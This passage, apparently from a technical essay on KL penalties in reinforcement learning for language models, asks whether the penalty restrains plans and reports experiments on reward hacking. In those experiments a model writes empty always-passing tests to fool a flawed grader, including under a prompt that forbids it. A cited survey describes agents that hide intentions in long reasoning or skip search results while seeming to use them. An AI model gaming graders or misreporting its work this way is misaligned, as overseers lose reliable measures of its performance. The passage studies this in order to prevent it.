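The effect of discounting depends heavily on whether the discount applies per turn or per token. In the 50-turn episode, a factor of 0.99 per turn reduces the total from 100 nats to 79. The same factor per token reduces it to 0.5 nats, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

### Does the penalty restrain plans or only sentences?

Contributors to AI safety forums disagree about whether a KL penalty affects a model's long-term plans. Sceptics think it does little more than keep the model's sentences natural. Others argue that modern reinforcement learning gradually moves probability from worse actions to better ones, so a model is unlikely to try something bizarre unless similar strategies have already succeeded. Even if they are right, it would be better to limit the change in outcomes than the change in actions.

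Under the chain rule, tokens that set the plan count in the same way as tokens that set the style. A plan adds more to the total KL the rarer it is under the base policy. Tirumala and colleagues consider a single base policy trained to serve many tasks. The best such policy behaves as if it picked a task at random and then acted as that task's specialist. If one task in 100 calls for a certain plan, a specialist that always follows the plan has a total KL of at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, however many steps the plan takes. The sceptics are therefore right that a penalty hardly restrains plans the base policy already contains.

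They are also right if the base policy receives too little information. Tirumala and colleagues tested base policies that observe only part of the situation, such as a simulated robot's joint positions but not its target. These policies can capture how the robot usually moves but not where it should go, so the penalty mostly preserves the style of movement. A language model receives the whole transcript, but a weak one may still predict sentences much better than it predicts the course of a long episode.

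But a penalty can favour honest plans over dishonest ones that earn the same reward. Suppose the base policy solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts and tricks the grader in one attempt in a million. If both earn full marks, the best policy under a penalty on the total KL divergence keeps their relative odds, so about one success in 10,000 is a trick. Without a penalty, a policy that always tricks the grader scores as well as one that always solves the problem. On problems that the base policy almost never solves, the penalty can favour the trick instead, because it may be the easiest way to earn the reward. A coefficient of 0.05 with a reward of 1 would multiply the trick's odds by 485 million.

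Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems, using a grader with a known flaw. The grader ran a test function that the model could write itself and accepted any function that finished without an error, so an empty test received the same reward as a correct solution. They measured real accuracy with proper tests, and counted a response as a hack if its solution was wrong and it defined a test that always passed. The figures below are for the system prompt used in training, averaged over several runs.

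| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.05) | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with the KL penalty applied only without a system prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without a penalty, the model hacked 53.6% of the time even under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. With the ordinary penalty, it never hacked under any of four prompts. An empty test is a few lines of fluent code, so the sceptics would expect a KL penalty to miss this kind of cheating.

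The penalty also removed most of the improvement in accuracy, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. Two other papers also criticise strong regularisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that limits on token probabilities reduce reward hacking but restrict the policy too much. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that such limits can stop a model from learning beyond its reference policy.

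The last row of the table comes from a method that Zhao and colleagues designed to avoid this drawback. It penalises divergence only on responses written without a system prompt, so the penalty does not apply under the training prompt. Hacking nearly disappeared under the training prompt as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made hacks rarer everywhere, so training seldom sampled one to reinforce. If so, a more capable model or one trained for longer might still discover the hack.

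Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. When they trained the same model directly on examples of hacking under one prompt, it hacked 69.0% of the time under that prompt and 69.5% under others. A similar penalty, again applied only without a system prompt, cut the average rate under other prompts to 10.7%, so its effect spread to prompts it did not cover. Under the training prompt, the model trained with the penalty still hacked 74.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues tested only fixed system prompts and single responses, and they leave open whether their findings extend to contexts that develop over several turns, as most of the context in an agent's episode does.

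Cheating by agents can also look more ordinary than an empty test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that hide their intentions inside very long chains of reasoning, and others that call a search tool as instructed but then guess the answer without using the results. Suppose the base policy ignores its search results in one episode out of 20. Another policy can ignore them every time with a total KL from the base policy of only about 3 nats. Over the 20,000 tokens of the illustrative episode, that is 0.00015 nats per token, far less than a slight change in writing style would add.
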